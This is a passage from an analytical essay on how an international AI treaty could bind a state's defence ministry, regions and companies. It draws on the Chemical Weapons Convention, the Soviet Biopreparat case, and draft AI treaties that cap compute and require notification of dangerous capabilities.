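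The words "any person acting for them" matter if the laboratory told nobody. Under the general rules, defence funding alone would not make the laboratory's silence attributable to A, but a tribunal would apply a special rule if the states had agreed on one in a treaty. A laboratory that trains a model to a ministry's specification is acting for the ministry in the ordinary sense of the words, but one that receives a general research grant is not. Even under this treaty, B would get no warning about models that laboratories train with their own money unless A also had to make its laboratories report.

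### The party, its regions and its companies

The safest party to name is the state or its government, even if an institute will do all the work. Naming "the Government of A, represented by its AI Institute" adds a few words to the title, but the institute's director then needs full powers to sign.

The conduct of any state organ can put the state in breach of a treaty, so a treaty between states does not strictly need a clause saying which organs it binds. Such a clause is still useful because it makes it hard to argue that a broadly worded commitment covers only civilian work, and it helps a ministry's lawyers answer military officers who ask whether the treaty applies to them. A closed list of ministries is risky because lawyers for any body missing from it will argue that the negotiators left it out on purpose. The wording "all organs of the state, including its armed forces and intelligence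 services" avoids that problem.

An agreement needs little extra drafting to cover regions, because under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds a state for its entire territory unless the parties intended otherwise. Federal governments often ask for an exception, known as a federal clause. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights instead extends to all parts of federal states "without any limitations or exceptions". A compromise for AI would give a federal government two years to obtain any provincial laws it needs. It would also have to tell the other parties which provinces still lack those laws, so that they at least know where they cannot expect a warning.

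An AI agreement that binds a state can miss the companies it owns, because ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's own. Trade negotiators have dealt with this by making the state answer for what its companies do. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that began among eleven Pacific countries, requires each party to ensure that its state-owned enterprises follow certain rules. It defines these as mainly commercial enterprises in which the state owns more than half of the shares, controls more than half of the votes, or can appoint most of the board. An AI treaty could use most of this approach, but it would have to drop the commercial condition, since a state-owned research laboratory may sell nothing. A duty that covers every company on the state's territory would be better, because the ownership definition would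 miss a laboratory in which a government fund held a fifth of the shares.

### Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention had to write such a duty because private companies make and use many of the chemicals that could go into weapons. They first bound the state itself. Under Article I, which India's authority for the convention reproduces in *Fundamental Provisions*, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations to use them. The convention permits some purposes, including protection against chemical weapons and military uses that don't rely on a chemical's toxicity, but it exempts no body, so the same prohibition covers an army laboratory and a fertiliser factory.

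Article VII then requires each state to extend the prohibition to other people on its territory. The text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site sets out three duties:

- The state must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids to states, and must back this with criminal law.
- It must not permit such activity in any place under its control, which could include a military base abroad.
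- It must extend its criminal law to its own nationals wherever they are.

Putting the last of these duties into domestic law can require careful drafting. Hong Kong has its own legal system, and its bill to carry out China's obligations covered acts abroad by Chinese nationals who were permanent residents of Hong Kong, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council. In Canada, *An Act to implement the Convention* includes a section that binds the Crown, which settles any doubt about whether the statute applies to the government itself.

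Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that passes the required statute and enforces it has largely done what it promised, even if a chemist breaks the law. Under an AI treaty modelled on this article, one state could complain that another had no law requiring laboratories to report dangerous capabilities, or had one and ignored it, without having to prove that a laboratory was acting for that state. The extract in Acts Online's *National Implementation Measures* also requires states to report the laws and administrative measures they have adopted, so a similar rule for AI would allow the complaint before any dangerous model appeared.

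States must also designate or establish a National Authority as the contact point for other parties and for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention. They have wide discretion over its form. According to the OPCW, it may be an existing department or a new agency, and it may carry out the whole convention itself or only liaise with the departments that do. A country with little chemical industry may need only one or two officials, while one with many plants to declare may need a separate agency.

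An AI institute could serve well as the contact point, provided the treaty places the duty to notify on the state. If the treaty says "the Institute shall notify", a government could excuse a failure to notify by saying the institute did not know. The wording "the State shall notify, through the Institute" makes the state answerable for what its defence ministry knows. The treaty should also provide that a message to the contact point counts as a message to the state, so that a government cannot claim as an excuse that the institute never passed it on.

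The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, is a close precedent for the 48-hour duty. It covers accidents at a state's own facilities and at those of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. Each party has to name a contact point that is available at all times. A separate article makes notification voluntary for accidents involving nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report them. That compromise would not have helped B much, since A's defence ministry could have chosen not to report.

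Domestic law can be narrower than the treaty it implements. Federal prosecutors used the American statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention to charge a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the car, front door and mailbox of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover her conduct, because Congress had not clearly intended to reach a local crime that state law could handle. The statute also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. A state that wants to know whether its partner's army is covered has to read the partner's statute as well as the treaty.

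### A pharmaceutical company that made weapons

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and became a party in 1975. Around the time it signed, it began a massive expansion of its offensive programme, which continued under Russia at least into the 1990s, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

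The defence ministry had its own laboratories, but much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 under a civilian agency for the microbiological industry. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes a pharmaceutical and vaccine company with about forty facilities, a dozen of them major complexes. About half of its staff developed weapons, and the other half did real medical work on cures and antidotes, which provided good cover for the weapons programme.

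The Biological Weapons Convention covered Biopreparat, because it binds the whole state and requires the state to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction or control from developing biological weapons. Soviet lawyers could not have defended the programme by arguing that Biopreparat was civilian. They would have had an argument if the convention had covered only armed forces, so the episode does support broad wording. It also supports applying the same rule to a ministry and to a company that works for it, since a government can move a programme from one to the other.

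The convention's great weakness was that it gave states no right to inspect one another for violations. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States could not demand an inspection. Chas (2022) notes that the full extent of the Soviet programme emerged only after two people defected. One of them, Vladimir Pasechnik, had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and left for Britain in 1989. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership had reached its decisions, so interviews with them could reveal the weapons work more easily than who had ordered it.

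Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered offensive biological weapons work to stop in April 1992. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to one another's non-military biological sites and left access to military sites for further talks. Western experts visited several Biopreparat institutes, but the three governments never agreed on the military visits, and the defence ministry's main laboratories stayed closed. An AI agreement that let inspectors into commercial data centres but left military access for later could easily end with the military sites still closed.

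### Limiting a security exclusion

Defence ministries will ask for exclusions, and some of their reasons are good. An army, for example, does not want foreign inspectors to learn which weaknesses its models can find in enemy networks. But in the notification case, an exclusion for all defence matters exempted the model that B most needed to hear about.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by protecting secrets during inspections without weakening the prohibition. Under "managed access", a state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, or let inspectors see only a random selection of rooms. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The technical methods that Baker and colleagues describe for AI are also meant to protect confidential information. They could verify military limits, among other rules, though they might miss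 a small military project.

A notification treaty could protect secrets by limiting what a warning contains. It might require state A to tell state B that a model on A's territory had shown a particular capability on an agreed list, but not who trained the model, where, or for what purpose. B could then check its own defences, and A's defence ministry would reveal much less than it would in an inspection, though B would still learn that the capability is within A's reach.

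If negotiators accept an exclusion, they need to decide who judges whether it applies. A clause covering whatever a state "considers" necessary for its security leaves most, but not all, of the judgment to that state. In 2008 the International Court of Justice ruled on a clause that let France refuse to send Djibouti a criminal case file if France considered that doing so might harm its essential interests. The Court held that France had to use this discretion in good faith. It accepted France's ground for refusing, but found that France had broken a separate duty to give reasons.

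An AI treaty could easily require states to give reasons when they use the exclusion. It could also require a minister to approve each use, and could end an exemption when a company offers the same model to civilian customers. These rules would not stop a determined government, but a minister who has to sign an exemption may hesitate more than an official who can use one without explanation.

### What the draft AI treaties cover

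Few complete drafts of an AI treaty exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The fullest draft so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen articles and a commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues describe the text as an illustration and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

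The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each party promises not to conduct any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. This limit is slightly below the scale of some leading models of 2025. A party must report any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations in advance to a new international technical body, whether the party or an entity within its jurisdiction is training the model. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then approve the run in writing.

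This wording covers a defence ministry's run as the party's own, and a state company or provincial university as an entity within the party's jurisdiction. In the notification case, A would probably have had to report the defence ministry's run before it began, regardless of whom the laboratory was acting for. The draft also treats any unauthorised development above the limits as aimed at superintelligence, so other states would not have to prove what a secret project was for.

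The draft does not name regions or state-owned companies and has no federal clause, but this is probably harmless because its general words cover them. It is weaker on work abroad. It has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on nationals, so a home state's promise on training runs may not cover a company that trains a model in a state outside the treaty. A separate article partly fills the gap for prohibited research by forbidding parties to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist it. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third.

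The draft does not exempt military projects. All clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in declared facilities under continuous monitoring, including clusters that belong to armies and intelligence agencies. The draft allows different methods at sensitive sites, such as more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The commentary concedes that these agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that lighter treatment could weaken the agreement if other parties thought it unfair. Lighter access also seems hard to reconcile with the rule that both countries' inspectors must be on site to approve a medium-sized run, because that rule has no version for secret facilities.

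The inspection clause has a more serious flaw. A party must open a suspected site within 24 hours if the agreement's Executive Council calls for an inspection, but the council decides by consensus and at first has only two members, the United States and China. Nothing in the draft stops a member from voting on an inspection of its own territory, so either country could keep inspectors out of its own military data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours, and the suspected state has no vote. This rule is much better for reaching an army, although no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

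Scher and colleagues rely on other means of pressure if the council is deadlocked. Each of the two powers would keep using its own intelligence services, and parties would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. As a last resort, a party could take "protective actions" against a project to build superintelligence, from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence, but many international lawyers would deny that the right extends to a threat so far from an actual attack. A state's defence ministry would certainly want to be consulted before the state joined, because joining would mean accepting that others might bomb its laboratories.

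Each party must also create or empower a domestic agency. Unlike the National Authority for chemical weapons, this agency is mainly meant to police research. It keeps in touch with researchers, imposes penalties and receives reports of accidental discoveries. The state must pass any laws the agency needs. The draft does not name an office to answer other governments, although a party has only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint.

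State B might still get no warning under this draft, because a treaty can bind every organ of State A without giving State B a right to one. The technical body can order a pause if a monitored run shows worrying capabilities, and it passes all its information to the United States and China. Other parties get details only if the body's director thinks that sharing them may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction.

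### Broad coverage or an early signature

Broad coverage of state bodies leaves a government fewer places to hide a project. It also protects honest governments from one another's suspicions. If country A's army is outside the agreement, country B has to assume that the army is doing work that the agreement forbids A's laboratories to do, and B may decide to do the same. Broad coverage also lets B bring a claim against country A itself, which has money to pay compensation, whichever office caused the breach.

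The main argument for narrow texts is that they can be agreed faster. States negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, and it entered into force only in 1997, four years after it opened for signature. If an AI agreement took as long, the technology would probably have changed by the time the agreement applied. Two institutes can agree on a memorandum without a vote in a legislature, and revise it when testing methods change. The people who sign it also understand what they are promising. States did agree quickly on the nuclear accident convention, which is a broad treaty, but only just after a disaster and with weapons left out of the binding duty.

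Acceptance matters as well as speed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the parties could not switch off one another's chips, so their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. He argues that a state that gives up too much sovereignty is then more likely to break the agreement. He would let a party leave after four months' notice, whereas Scher and colleagues require twelve months and the removal or destruction of the party's large chip clusters. An army outside the treaty may be better than one that joins and cheats, because the other parties know it isn't bound. But Finke also expects states that take the danger as seriously as nuclear war to accept more intrusion, as they did with international inspections of nuclear plants. Defence ministries may therefore resist broad coverage less in a few years than they do now.

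When an institute signs an agreement, its partner may also mistake the institute's promise for one made by the whole government. Stating that "this memorandum covers only information held by the Institute and does not cover military projects" would reduce that risk. Officials may dislike including this sentence because it makes the agreement look small.

Governments can use different types of agreement for different commitments. Scher and colleagues expect that several agreements would cover the parts of their draft. They sketch a sequence that begins with joint declarations and early exchanges of information, then moves to secure channels and advance notice of large training runs before any binding limits. The risk is that governments stop at the early stages, as the three powers did with visits to biological laboratories. Writing a date for the next stage into the first agreement would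 make stopping more embarrassing.

A short treaty on notification could contain a single duty that binds all state organs and requires a domestic law on reporting by laboratories. The two institutes could keep the list of capabilities and the testing methods in an annex and revise it without a new ratification. A's defence ministry would only have to agree to pass on a brief warning, and B would no longer depend on what A's institute happened to know. If the ministry refuses even that, B should ask for the exclusion in writing and continue its own monitoring.
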